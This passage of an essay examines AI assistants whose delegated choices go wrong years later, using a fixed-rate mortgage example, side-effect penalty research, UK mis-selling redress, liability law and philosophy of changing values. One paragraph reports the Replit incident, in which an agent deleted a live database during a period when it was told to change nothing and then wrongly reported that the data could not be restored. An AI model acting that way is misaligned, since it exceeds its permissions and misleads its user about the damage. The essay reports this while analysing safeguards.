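| Stay flexible for one year, then decide | +2,400 | 0 | +1,440 |

If the assistant compares only the first two rows, it will recommend fixing the rate now. The third row, waiting, is better than fixing now by an average of 1,320 pounds. Waiting gives up 600 pounds of savings if the borrower stays, but avoids a loss of 4,200 pounds if the borrower moves.

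This gain depends on learning something before making the choice. If the borrower still didn't know after a year whether the move was coming, fixing for the remaining four years would lose 480 pounds on average, so the borrower would stay flexible and gain nothing. Fixing at the start would have been slightly better. Waiting is therefore a weak protection against the slowest harms. A doctor who put off prescribing DES for a year would have learned nothing about a cancer that appeared 15 to 22 years after birth. Waiting can also remove an option, because the fixed rate may have risen by the following year and the borrower could no longer get the original one.

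The value of waiting, like the value of a clarifying question, depends on the assistant's own estimates. Waiting is better if the chance of a move is above 12.5%, but an assistant that misreads the borrower and puts that chance at 1% will recommend fixing now.

### Can an assistant tell what is irreversible?

In response, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested in 2018 that an assistant should do nothing irreversible with a large effect until it understands its principal well. Defenders of Christiano's ranking of research problems relied on this blunt rule.

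Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI safety, asked how a system could tell which actions are reversible without already knowing what people value. Nobody can reverse all the consequences of an action. When people call an action reversible, they mean that they can get back what they cared about. For example, returning a coat gets the buyer's money back but not the afternoon spent shopping, and people still call the purchase reversible because few of them mind losing the afternoon.

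Dai acknowledged that the rule could work for a system that is only slightly unsure about a person's values. It could list the plausible possibilities and avoid actions that would be irreversible under any of them. A system that is very unsure could not do this, because almost any action is irreversible according to some set of values. His example was a person who cares only about preventing suffering and thinks settling other planets would create a great deal of it. For that person, spending this year's money on anything except preventing space settlement might be an irreversible mistake.

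Shah replied that he had meant something less exact: the system should avoid actions that would seem crazy to a person and ask first when in doubt, much as most employees know which decisions need their manager's approval. It could also begin with a small range of actions and take on more as people worked out what they wanted. This answers the space settlement example well, since an assistant can book a dentist's appointment without resolving the ethics of the distant future.

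Asking first is less helpful with the mortgage. A sensible assistant would ask before committing someone to a large loan, and the borrower would say yes. But that approval covers the loan as a whole, while the mistake concerns one of its terms. To protect the borrower, the assistant would have to ask about that term, for instance "Leaving within five years would cost about 3% of what you still owe. Is that all right?" The misreading of the borrower that led to the mistake also keeps the assistant from asking this. If it misreads 2% of borrowers, its judgment of what is reversible may look 98% accurate, yet it is wrong for the people who needed the warning.

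Alex Turner, then developing a way to measure an AI system's impact, replied instead that a system can measure how much an action changes a person's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, including random ones, without knowing the person's actual goals. In his experiments, penalising such changes produced the cautious behaviour he wanted. He accepted that a system might still damage something valuable that its list of goals didn't represent, but expected such losses to be small.

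I think this is the strongest answer to Dai, because it doesn't rely on the judgment that has already gone wrong. A loan with a £6,000 exit charge makes it harder to take a job in another city, move in with a partner or sell up and travel. The assistant could count that against the loan even if it believes the borrower has no plans to move.

### Penalties for side effects

Researchers have worked out this idea most fully for reinforcement learning agents. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, working at the AI company DeepMind, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

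total reward = task reward − β × *d*(actual state, baseline state)

The agent compares the results of its actions with a baseline state of the world. *d* measures how far the actual state departs from that baseline, and β sets how much side effects matter. The measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent could still reach each possible state. It distinguishes large losses from small ones, whereas a rule that only penalises irreversible actions treats breaking one vase like breaking a hundred, and would treat a non-refundable train ticket like a non-refundable deposit on a house.

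The choice of baseline determines whether the penalty catches delayed harm. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, it has a reason to prevent any change, even a person eating their lunch. If it compares the present with a world in which it had never acted, it may undo its own good work. In one test, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it could fall and break, then put it back because the vase would have broken without the agent's help.

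Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared the present with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This prevents the cancelling out but misses delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on the belt receives no penalty then, because the vase is still intact. When the vase later breaks, the agent still receives no penalty, because the breakage is already part of the baseline.

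Krakovna and colleagues simulate what happens if the agent puts the vase on the belt and what happens if it doesn't, with the agent doing nothing more in either case. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the agent receives the penalty when it acts. An earlier method compared the two worlds at one future moment and missed any later differences. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all future steps, giving step *k* a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

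The weight an agent gives to slow harms depends heavily on its discount factor γ. If each step is a month, a permanent harm that starts in month 36 has γ³⁶ of the weight it would have if it started immediately. That is 70% if γ is 0.99, but only 2% if γ is 0.9. If a developer chose 0.9 for convenience, the agent would almost ignore the mortgage charge.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that looking ahead in this way still misses some delayed effects. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The simulation penalises the agent for opening the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside with the door open, the baseline again includes the broken vase, because that is what happens if the agent does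 nothing, so it has no reason to go back and close the door. The paper recommends comparing the agent's behaviour with inaction from the start, which gives it a reason to close the door.

The earlier agent put the vase back on the belt under this same baseline. Both agents undo an effect of their own actions, but closing the door is helpful while returning the vase is absurd. The difference is what the person wanted, so a smaller version of Dai's objection applies here too.

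The simulation also has to assume what the agent will do after its current action. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), a review of these methods, criticises the assumption that the agent will do nothing. Such an agent couldn't plan its landing when considering a jump. A mortgage assistant that made this assumption would leave out of its simulation the reminder it would send five years later to look for a new deal.

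Relative reachability has an advantage for delegated choices because it counts a lost option even if the person never tries to use it. It would therefore register the harm to the borrower who turned down the job. But the experiments used tiny grid worlds with a few objects, where a program can list every state, and in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues gave every possible future goal equal weight. Nobody can list every state of a borrower's life, so a developer would have to choose a manageable set of futures, such as moving, losing a job or having a child, and decide how much each one matters. A wrong choice would affect every borrower, although people could inspect the list before anyone took out a loan.

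### What undo tools can reverse

Software companies have built ways to undo changes made by AI agents. In September 2025 Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code, its programming agent. The tool saves the state of the code before each edit so that the user can return to an earlier version. Checkpoints cover the edits Claude makes with its file-editing tools, but not the changes it makes to files by running commands. Claude Code deletes checkpoints after 30 days by default. In August 2025 the data-security company Rubrik announced Agent Rewind, which records what an agent did and restores the affected files, databases and settings from backups.

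In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a period when he had told it to change nothing, then reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. The incident showed that rollback tools are valuable and that an agent's own judgment of them may be unreliable. The agent's mistake about rollback caused alarm but no lasting loss. It would be more dangerous for an agent to treat an irreversible action as reversible.

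Some researchers build the advice to avoid irreversible actions into an agent's rules. STRATUS, a 2025 system of AI agents that repairs faults in cloud computing services, takes only actions it can undo, and reverses any repair that leaves the service worse than before. This works partly because everyone agrees what "worse" means for a cloud service, and the system can measure it within minutes. People don't all agree on what makes a mortgage outcome worse, and a system can't measure it that quickly.

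Most ways of undoing an action also expire long before a slow harm appears:

| Action by an assistant | How to undo it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an email through Gmail | Cancel sending | Up to 30 seconds |
| Buys most goods online for a UK customer | Cancel the order and return the goods | 14 days after delivery |
| Edits a file in Claude Code | Restore a checkpoint | 30 days by default |
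| Changes a database on Amazon's managed service | Restore an automatic backup | Up to 35 days |
| Arranges the five-year mortgage | Repay early and pay the charge | None, but it costs 3% |

These limits suit mistakes that somebody notices quickly, as happens with many of an agent's mistakes. But the mortgage harm appears after 36 months, when every other time limit in the table has passed. Keeping backups longer would help only a little, because restoring a three-year-old database would erase three years of legitimate changes along with the mistake, and the operator would have to separate the two by hand.

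Undo tools also work only on records that the operator controls. Restoring a customer database doesn't recall the emails that an agent sent to the people in it, and deleting a borrower's salary from the assistant's memory doesn't remove it from the files of the 20 brokers who received it. An operator can sometimes add a delay that leaves time to catch an error. It could hold each outgoing email for an hour, or ask brokers for quotes without giving the borrower's name until the borrower picks one. Similarly, before the borrower signs a mortgage, the assistant could ask for a loan that can be transferred to a new home without an early repayment charge. Many UK lenders offer this, though the borrower has to qualify again when they move. An assistant that asked for this feature by default would protect some of the borrowers it had misunderstood, even without knowing which ones.

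## Compensation and time limits: the record of financial products

When nobody can undo a choice, premise 4 of the correctability argument can still hold if somebody pays for the loss. Finance is the closest human precedent, because an adviser or salesperson picks a product for a client who may be content with it for years. UK firms have paid tens of billions of pounds to customers whom they overcharged or sold the wrong product. But a salesperson on commission can sell a bad product without misreading the client, and only an honest misreading resembles a well-meaning assistant's mistake.

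### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) was meant to cover a borrower's loan repayments if they fell ill or lost their job. According to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog proposes June 2019 deadline for PPI claims*, banks sold nearly 50 million policies over about 20 years from the early 1990s, often bundling them into loans without the buyer's knowledge. Some buyers could never have claimed, for instance because the policy excluded self-employed people.

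Most buyers of payment protection insurance lost money from the first premium without noticing. Complaints began to rise in 2007. By April 2020 firms had received more than 32.4 million complaints since 2011 and repaid over 38 billion pounds, according to *Payment protection insurance complaints deadline* (2020) from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. The regulator calls this by far the largest repayment to consumers in the country's history.

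Firms repaid customers on two grounds. The first was mis-selling, which included selling cover to people who couldn't use it. The firm returned the whole premium and any interest the customer had paid on it. The second came from a 2014 Supreme Court case brought by Susan Plevin, whose lender hadn't told her that commission took about 72% of her premium. The judges held that this made her relationship with the lender unfair under the Consumer Credit Act. The FCA's *Rules and guidance on payment protection insurance complaints* (2015) acknowledged that no regulatory rule had required lenders to disclose the commission. It proposed refunding only the part above half the premium:

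refund = (commission share − 50%) × premium + interest paid on that part + 8% a year

If a policy cost 2,000 pounds and 70% of that was commission, the refund would be 400 pounds plus interest. Near the end of the exercise, the average payment was about 2,000 pounds for a mis-sale and 740 pounds for undisclosed commission.

Sellers of unusable insurance had either never asked about the client's work or ignored the answer. That looks like misreading the client, but commission gave sellers a reason not to ask, and the complaint figures don't separate careless sellers from greedy ones. The motive made no difference to the refund for clients who had lost the full price of an unsuitable product. That is encouraging for people whom an AI assistant misreads, although the firms had broken sales rules and the assistant may not have.

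A refund was a good remedy for people who never needed the insurance, but it did less for someone who lost their job, found that the policy excluded them and fell behind on the loan.

### The PPI deadline

The FCA surveyed more than 20,000 consumers and found that 74% had heard of PPI and most of those knew it had problems, but many who meant to complain hadn't got round to it. Firms also wrote to more than 5 million customers they considered likely victims. In 2017 the regulator set a deadline of 29 August 2019 for new complaints and made 18 firms pay £42.2 million for a campaign to advertise the deadline.

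Consumer groups objected that a deadline was wrong in principle and would leave people uncompensated. The regulator replied that an open-ended process gave people no reason to act, and that evidence about old sales was getting worse. Complaints then rose from 3.7 million in the campaign's first 10 months to 8.9 million in its last 14, including 1.4 million in August 2019. The deadline did prompt claims, but it couldn't help anyone who still didn't know they had a policy. People could still go to court after it passed.

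### Motor finance commissions

Car dealers often arrange the buyer's loan, and the lender pays them commission. Some agreements let the dealer earn more by raising the buyer's interest rate, and the FCA banned these in 2021. In October 2024 the Court of Appeal held lenders liable to three car buyers over commissions that the buyers hadn't properly agreed to. The Supreme Court reversed most of that ruling on 1 August 2025, holding that a dealer acts for itself and owes the buyer no duty of loyalty. But it upheld the claim of one buyer, Marcus Johnson, that his loan was unfair, partly because the undisclosed commission equalled 55% of the total he was charged for the credit.

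The FCA then designed a compensation scheme for loans taken out from 6 April 2007 to 1 November 2024. According to Financial Institutions News, a customer qualifies if nobody told them about a commission linked to their interest rate, a high commission, or an exclusive tie between lender and dealer. The FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026) counts 12.1 million eligible agreements and expects firms to pay customers 7.5 billion pounds, assuming 75% of those eligible take part. LBC's *Motor finance compensation scheme set for legal challenge next February* gives the average payment as 829 pounds.

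Firms apply a standard reduction to the interest rate, 21% for loans before April 2014 and 17% for later ones, instead of working out what rate each borrower would have got from an honest dealer. The regulator estimates that firms would spend 6 billion pounds more without a scheme. A formula makes sense when, as with rofecoxib, researchers can measure the harm to a group but not to each person in it, though it will overpay some people and underpay others.

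By late November 2026 the scheme had paid nobody. Three lenders and the campaign group Consumer Voice had challenged it, and the Upper Tribunal suspended parts of it in July. The tribunal will hear the case from 16 February to 3 March 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Motor Finance Update* (2026). Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the regulator had split the scheme at April 2014 because it feared a challenge to its power to cover loans from as far back as 2007 and didn't want that dispute to delay payments on newer loans.

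In early November the regulator said that lenders could make settlement offers in the meantime, provided they were no lower than the scheme would pay. Acceptance is final, so customers keep the money if the tribunal cuts compensation but can't ask for more if the tribunal raises it. ABC Money's *FCA sets rules for car finance settlement offers* (2026) reports that in a poll of 590 people who had complained or were thinking of it, 61% said they would accept an offer. Barclays announced offers, but the FCA soon told it to pause them. The regulator had found an error in the data behind the 17% figure, worth less than £10 per agreement on average, according to Auto Express' *£10 error could delay car finance scandal compensation for millions of drivers*. Consumer Voice fears that the error also led lenders to wrongly tell some customers that they had no claim.

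Payments should start in 2027 if the tribunal upholds the scheme and nobody appeals, and in 2028 or later otherwise. Someone who borrowed in April 2007 will have waited at least about 20 years.

This case has little in common with a well-meaning assistant's mistake. Dealers generally knew that the buyer wanted a cheap loan, and some had a reason to arrange an expensive one. The duty of loyalty that the Court of Appeal had found would not help the mortgage borrower either. An operator might well owe that duty, since its assistant, unlike a car dealer, acts for the borrower. But the duty forbids serving someone else's interests, and an assistant doesn't break it by trying to serve the borrower and misjudging what they want.

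### Endowment mortgages

Endowment mortgages are a closer comparison. Many UK homebuyers in the 1980s and 1990s paid only the interest on their loan and put monthly savings into an investment policy that was supposed to repay the loan itself after about 25 years. When returns fell, many policies were on course to pay out less than the borrowers owed.

Suppose a homebuyer borrowed 50,000 pounds and the adviser assumed 7.5% annual growth, so the buyer saved 57 pounds a month. If the investment actually grew at 5% from the start, and ignoring charges, the fund would fall behind the plan slowly at first:

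| Years since purchase | Planned fund | Actual fund | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,134 pounds | 3,876 pounds | 258 pounds |
| 10 | 10,142 pounds | 8,851 pounds | 1,291 pounds |
| 15 | 18,872 pounds | 15,234 pounds | 3,638 pounds |
| 25 | 50,000 pounds | 33,942 pounds | 16,058 pounds |

An adviser who recommended this plan to someone who wanted above all to be sure of owning their home had misread what the client cared about. Other clients understood the risk and accepted it for a chance of a surplus. Whether the advice was bad therefore depended on the client's wishes, as it does with the fixed-rate loan. Advisers also earned commission on these policies, so in many cases both misreading the client and the commission contributed to the bad advice.

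| Product | Misreading of the client | Conflict of interest | When the loss arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI | Cover that the buyer couldn't use or didn't want | Commission, often undisclosed | From the first premium |
| Motor finance | Little or none | Dealers earned more from dearer loans | From the first repayment |
| Endowment mortgage | An uncertain investment for someone who wanted certainty | Commission on the policy | Mostly in the last ten years |

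### How long a claim lasts

To be compensated for a late loss, a person must also still have the right to claim. A limitation period is the time a person has to bring a claim. It protects defendants from answering for events that nobody can reconstruct, but if it starts when the choice is made, it may end before a slow harm appears. Many legal systems therefore have a discovery rule, which starts a second period when the injured person knows, or should know, enough to complain. Some add a final cut-off that ends all claims, whether or not anyone has discovered the harm.

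Under the general rule in the FCA's *Payment protection insurance complaints* (2017), customers of UK financial firms have six years from the event to complain, or three years from when they knew or should have known they had grounds to, whichever is later. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles these disputes free for customers, applies the same limits. In 2025 the UK government proposed adding an absolute ten-year limit, with exceptions.

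In England and Wales, the Limitation Act 1980 sets the time limits for going to court. A claim for breach of contract expires six years after the breach. A claim in negligence for a financial loss expires six years after the loss arises or three years after the claimant could first have known about it, whichever is later, with a final cut-off 15 years after the negligent act.

The mortgage borrower has plenty of time under any of these rules, because the charge falls due in month 36 and even the strictest period runs to month 72. The endowment buyer doesn't, because six years after the sale the fund is only a few hundred pounds behind, and at the 15-year cut-off the buyer can see less than a quarter of the final shortfall. A warning can also shorten the time to complain. If the insurer writes in year 10 to say that the policy may fall short, the buyer has until year 13 to go to the ombudsman,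 which is 12 years before the loan is due, and most people would find it hard to complain about a loss that hasn't happened yet.

The Act is stricter when a defendant deliberately hid a relevant fact. The period then doesn't start until the claimant discovers the fact or could reasonably have done so, and the 15-year cut-off doesn't apply. So someone cheated by a hidden commission may be able to sue decades later, when someone who lost as much through an honest mistake no longer can. This is fair to honest advisers, but it leaves the victims of value-inference errors with the shorter limits.

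### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules that let people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. It treats software, including cloud software, as a product, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording excluded 9 December itself, and the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this.

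An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the symptoms of a personal injury were slow to emerge. Under the ten-year limit, a daughter exposed to DES who fell ill between the ages of 15 and 22 would have lost her claim before her illness began. Under the 25-year limit, her claim would have expired about two to ten years after she fell ill.

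The Directive also makes it easier to prove what caused a harm. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can also have it presumed. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions, or escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That defence suits late harms particularly well, though member states may restrict it.

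These rules would do little for the mortgage borrower, even one in the EU. They cover death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless it is used only for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. A purely financial loss doesn't qualify on its own, and neither does a breach of privacy, such as an assistant giving a borrower's salary to 20 brokers.

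The definition of a defect is a second obstacle. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what any particular person expected. An assistant that keeps most people safe but misreads one person's wishes may therefore not be defective. Under the Directive, information also isn't a product, so courts may have to decide whether bad advice is a fault in the software or information the software supplied. The Directive would be more useful to someone whose assistant recommended a diet that damaged their kidneys over eight years. People can still bring other claims, such as breach of contract, under national law.

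### Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories

Late harm can also make it impossible to identify who is responsible. Judith Sindell's mother took DES while pregnant with her, and Sindell later had a malignant bladder tumour removed. She sued eleven drug companies but couldn't say which had made her mother's pills. About 200 companies had sold the drug, and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whichever brand they had. The trial court dismissed her case.

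In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California reversed this by four votes to three. It started from a 1948 case in which two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man and nobody could tell whose shot hit him. The court had made each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot wasn't his. That rule would be unfair with 200 companies, because quite possibly none of the five still in the case had made the pills.

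The majority therefore divided the damages by market share. If a plaintiff sues companies that together made a substantial share of the DES sold for preventing miscarriage, each pays a part of the damages equal to its share, unless it proves that it couldn't have made the pills in question. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

Suppose a company made 30% of the pills and DES injured 1,000 women, each owed $100,000. If every woman could trace the pills that injured her, the company would pay 300 women in full, or $30 million. Under market-share liability, it pays $30,000 to each of the 1,000, which is also $30 million. The company pays for roughly the harm it did, but most of its money goes to women injured by other companies' pills.

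Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company would have to pay even when it had probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury. He added that the cost would fall only on companies that California's courts could reach. The majority answered that careless manufacturers should bear the loss rather than an innocent plaintiff. It also held the companies partly responsible for the lack of proof, because they had sold a drug whose effects took years to appear.

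That last reason would also apply to an operator whose assistant makes choices that go wrong years later, but dividing liability by market share would work poorly for assistants. It worked for DES because the pills were identical and carried the same risk. Two mortgage assistants with equal market shares could misread 2% and 0.2% of borrowers, so a court would need to know their error rates. If an operator kept logs, the court would not have to guess.

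A court could extend the idea to cases where the cause itself is uncertain. In the earlier example, misreadings raise the share of borrowers who regret a fixed-rate loan from 10% to 12%, so the assistant caused one regret in six. Courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, so no borrower could win on those figures alone. Proportional liability would give each borrower who regrets the loan a sixth of the 6,000-pound charge, or 1,000 pounds. *Sindell* didn't extend liability to such cases, and its rule still requires that the defendants did something wrong.

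### Whether the borrower gets the 6,000 pounds back

Compensation is normally meant to put a person in the position they would have been in with good advice. The borrower in the earlier example could therefore claim only the net loss of 4,200 pounds.

The borrower has a weak claim against the lender, which stated the charge in the loan documents, didn't choose the loan, and didn't have an unfair relationship with the borrower of the kind in Plevin's case. A claim against the company that trained the underlying model is nearly as weak, since the company may have no contract with the borrower and its product didn't cause the kind of injury that product liability covers. The remaining possible defendant is the operator that sold the assistant.

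If the operator is an authorised mortgage adviser, it must take reasonable steps to recommend a loan that suits the client's needs. An assistant that never asked whether the borrower might move would probably fail that test, and the borrower could complain to the ombudsman, who decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. But suppose the assistant asked "Do you have any plans to move?" and the borrower truthfully said no, although they would have paid to stay free to move. The assistant misjudged what the borrower cared about, but it took a reasonable step and recorded the answer, so the operator broke no rule and the borrower would probably recover nothing.

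If the operator sells a general assistant and isn't authorised to give mortgage advice, the ombudsman can't normally help. The borrower would have to sue for negligence or breach of contract. UK consumer law requires a trader to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, but courts have hardly begun to decide how that applies to an AI assistant. Reasonable care is a standard of conduct, so an operator can meet it and still be wrong about some clients. An operator whose assistant reads 98% of borrowers correctly could argue that it took reasonable care, and the borrower would reply that a careful operator would have asked one more question. Few people would pay a lawyer to settle that over 4,200 pounds. The borrower who turned down the job has an even weaker claim, because they have no charge to recover.

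An operator could promise compensation without waiting for a court to find fault. If its assistant misreads 2% of borrowers and each loses 4,200 pounds, this guarantee would cost 84 pounds per loan. It would also give the operator a financial reason to ask better questions, since each misreading it prevented would save 4,200 pounds. But it would be hard to decide who qualifies. Suppose another 1,000 borrowers in every 10,000 knowingly accept the charge and later pay it. If they all claim that the assistant misread them, the cost rises to 504 pounds per loan. Some would be lying, but others would sincerely believe that they had always wanted to be free to move.

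## When the person's values change before the outcome arrives

An operator that compensates borrowers its assistant misread must distinguish them from borrowers who later changed their minds. Both regret the loan, and both may sincerely say that they always wanted to be free to move. Premise 5 of the correctability argument is that the principal's later judgment is a fair standard for the choice. But the longer an outcome takes to arrive, the more time there is for the principal to start wanting something else.

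### One career choice, three people

Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) describes a choice between two jobs. One pays a lot but takes eighty hours a week, and the other pays enough to live on and leaves much more time for family. Suppose Maya, Tom and Ruth each ask an assistant to make this choice for them. It picks the well-paid job for all three, and five years later each of them judges the result.

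Maya wanted money and promotion, and the assistant understood this. She has since come to care more about her family and regrets taking the job. Tom wanted evenings with his children, but because he mentioned salary in his request, the assistant inferred that money mattered most to him. He regrets taking the job too. Ruth wanted the same as Tom, and the assistant misread her in the same way, but the work changed her. She now enjoys the pressure, would find the quieter job boring, and is glad she took this one.

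| Person | Wanted at the time | Assistant inferred | Verdict after five years | Misread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Money and promotion | Money and promotion | Regret | No |
| Tom | Time with family | Money and promotion | Regret | Yes |
| Ruth | Time with family | Money and promotion | Glad | Yes |

Someone who had only the verdicts would judge the assistant correctly in Tom's case, but they would wrongly blame it for misreading Maya and miss what it did wrong with Ruth.

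Mistakes like these could swamp the useful evidence. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 such choices and misreads 20 people, of whom 12 regret the job and 8 grow to like it. If 10% of the other 980 also come to regret their jobs, the operator hears from 110 unhappy people, only 12 of whom the assistant misread, and never hears from the 8 it misread who grew to like the job.

A value-inference error is a mistake about what the principal wants, so whether an assistant misread someone depends on what that person wanted when they delegated the choice. If most people who take jobs like Maya's in their twenties regret it in their thirties, the assistant should have told her so. But failing to foresee her change of heart would be a mistake about the facts, and the remedy is a better forecast. Whether the choice was a good one is a harder question, and philosophers disagree about how much a person's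 later opinion should count.

### Harman on being glad later

People often reason that they will be glad they did something, so they should do it. Harman thinks this is good reasoning for someone deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, but bad reasoning for a fourteen-year-old deciding whether to have a child. The girl can predict that she will love the child and be reasonably glad she had it, but she should still wait.

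Harman argues against a principle that would justify the girl's reasoning. Under this principle, if you expect to have a reasonable preference later, and will be no worse informed or worse at judging by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because the aim of belief is always truth, whereas what it is reasonable to prefer can change as you change and come to love different people. The mother's preference is reasonable because she loves her child, but the fourteen-year-old does not have a child yet.

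Ruth's case is closer to another of Harman's examples, in which someone who likes to challenge authority considers joining the Army Reserves. Service would make them tougher and more respectful of authority, and they would come to value both changes. Harman doesn't accept this as a good reason to join. Similarly, Ruth's gladness is genuine, but it doesn't show that the job suited the person she was when she asked for advice.

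Harman still treats later gladness as evidence, because people are usually glad of a choice when it was the better one. But gladness isn't good evidence if it is unreasonable, rests on misleading information, or comes from love for someone. Nor is it good evidence if the person can no longer identify with who they would otherwise have been, as may be true of Ruth.

The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that Harman's examples refute the principle only where love is involved. Harman answered that once the general principle has failed, there is no reason to believe a narrower version. But a rule with exceptions can be reliable elsewhere, and nobody's child depends on Ruth's job. Another of Harman's examples is a better reply to Pettit: it would be unreasonable to hope for a terrible experience later this year, even if afterwards one would reasonably value the character it had built.

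### Paul on choices nobody can evaluate in advance

L. A. Paul, in a 2014 book, instead questioned the earlier person's judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it and also changes what they care about most. Becoming a parent is the main example. People who don't know what an experience will be like can't say how much they will value it, so they can't use the usual method of multiplying values by probabilities. By this argument, Ruth may have had no settled preference between the jobs for the assistant to misread.

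Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa object with the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, though none of them can describe it. They argue that looking inside is rational, so people can know that an experience is valuable without knowing what it is like. Paul replies that people who choose a new life on such grounds are relying on other people's values, and that a choice this personal should rest on their own.

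Another philosopher, Sarah Moss, gives a reason to be careful with other people's reports. Suppose half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided whether to have an epidural doesn't know that her own chance of finding childbirth miraculous is 50%. An assistant that told Ruth how many people enjoy eighty-hour weeks would have the same problem if it didn't know what kind of person she was.

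Paul's argument is less convincing for jobs than for parenthood. Someone who has worked sixty hours a week has a fair idea of what eighty would be like, and Tom already knew what an evening with his children was like. But the argument identifies choices where an assistant can't find out what the person wants just by asking a better question.

### Pettigrew on weighing different selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book published in 2019, gives every version of a person some say. He compares a person to a company whose present self is the chief executive, deciding on behalf of past, present and future selves. With one present and one future self, the rule is:

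value of a choice = *w*₁ × *U*₁ + *w*₂ × *U*₂

*U*₁ is the present self's rating of the life that would follow, *U*₂ is the rating by the self living that life, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose Ruth rated the quiet job 12 and the well-paid job 8 when she asked. She would still have rated the quiet job 12 after taking it, so it scores 12 under any weights. But she took the well-paid job, and now rates it 20. If her earlier self has three quarters of the weight, the well-paid job scores 6 + 5 = 11, and the assistant chose badly. If the weights are equal, it scores 4 + 10 = 14, and the assistant chose well by luck.

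Ruth is glad if, by the values she holds now, she prefers the job she has to the one she turned down. Neither calculation measures that. Pettigrew compares how highly Ruth rates her life with how highly she would have rated it if she had taken the quiet job. He illustrates the difference with two menus. The first comes with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. The second comes with a pill that makes you hate both, chocolate slightly less, and then you get the chocolate. You will prefer chocolate after either pill, but the sorbet menu is clearly better. So Maya's regret doesn't prove that she would have been happier in the quiet job.

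Paul (2022) objects that this method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. It also assumes that a rating of 20 means the same before and after someone's values change, which is hard to establish. Pettigrew adds in *Nudging for changing selves* (2022) that people often haven't decided how much weight to give their future selves. An assistant would have to guess that weight, which is another way it could misread them.

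The rule also favors those who can change people's values. With three quarters of the weight on Ruth's earlier self, the well-paid job, which she rates only 8 now, beats the quiet one if she would later rate it above 24. A job she rates 0 now would also beat it if she would later rate that job above 48. Pettigrew accepts a conclusion of this kind. In his example, someone rates staying child-free at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would rate parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38, and he concludes that a government could legitimately nudge this person to adopt. The rule would give a lot of power to an adviser that both predicts and influences how people change.

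### How knowing the result biases the verdict

Maya's verdict would be unreliable even if her values had stayed the same, because she knows how the choice turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a doctor performed a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but had an 8% death rate. The students knew these odds. They rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

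When two cases differed only in the result, students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the failed version higher 9% of the time. Otherwise they rated both equally, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The gap between success and failure was larger, at about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, and was still about 0.6 among people who said the outcome shouldn't count.

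Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out. Hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975, affects people's sense of what was predictable. In his experiments, as Baron and Hershey describe them, people read about a situation and estimated the chances of different endings. Those who knew the ending gave it a higher probability than those who didn't, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

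If the assistant had warned Maya of a small risk of exhaustion and she then became exhausted, she might remember the risk as obvious. Even if she remembered the odds correctly, she would probably judge the advice more harshly than it deserved. She might also stop delegating to an assistant that had understood her, since Baron and Hershey found that people were less willing to let someone decide for them after a bad result.

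These experiments used short descriptions of other people's decisions and didn't test whether people misremember their own earlier wishes, which an operator would need to know to tell Maya's case from Tom's. But in both cases, as Baron and Hershey argue, a bad result can suggest that the decision-maker had the probabilities wrong, especially over a series of similar decisions, but it isn't evidence of what they valued. Maya's exhaustion is evidence about the assistant's forecast, not about what she wanted five years earlier.

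### Assistants that change what people want

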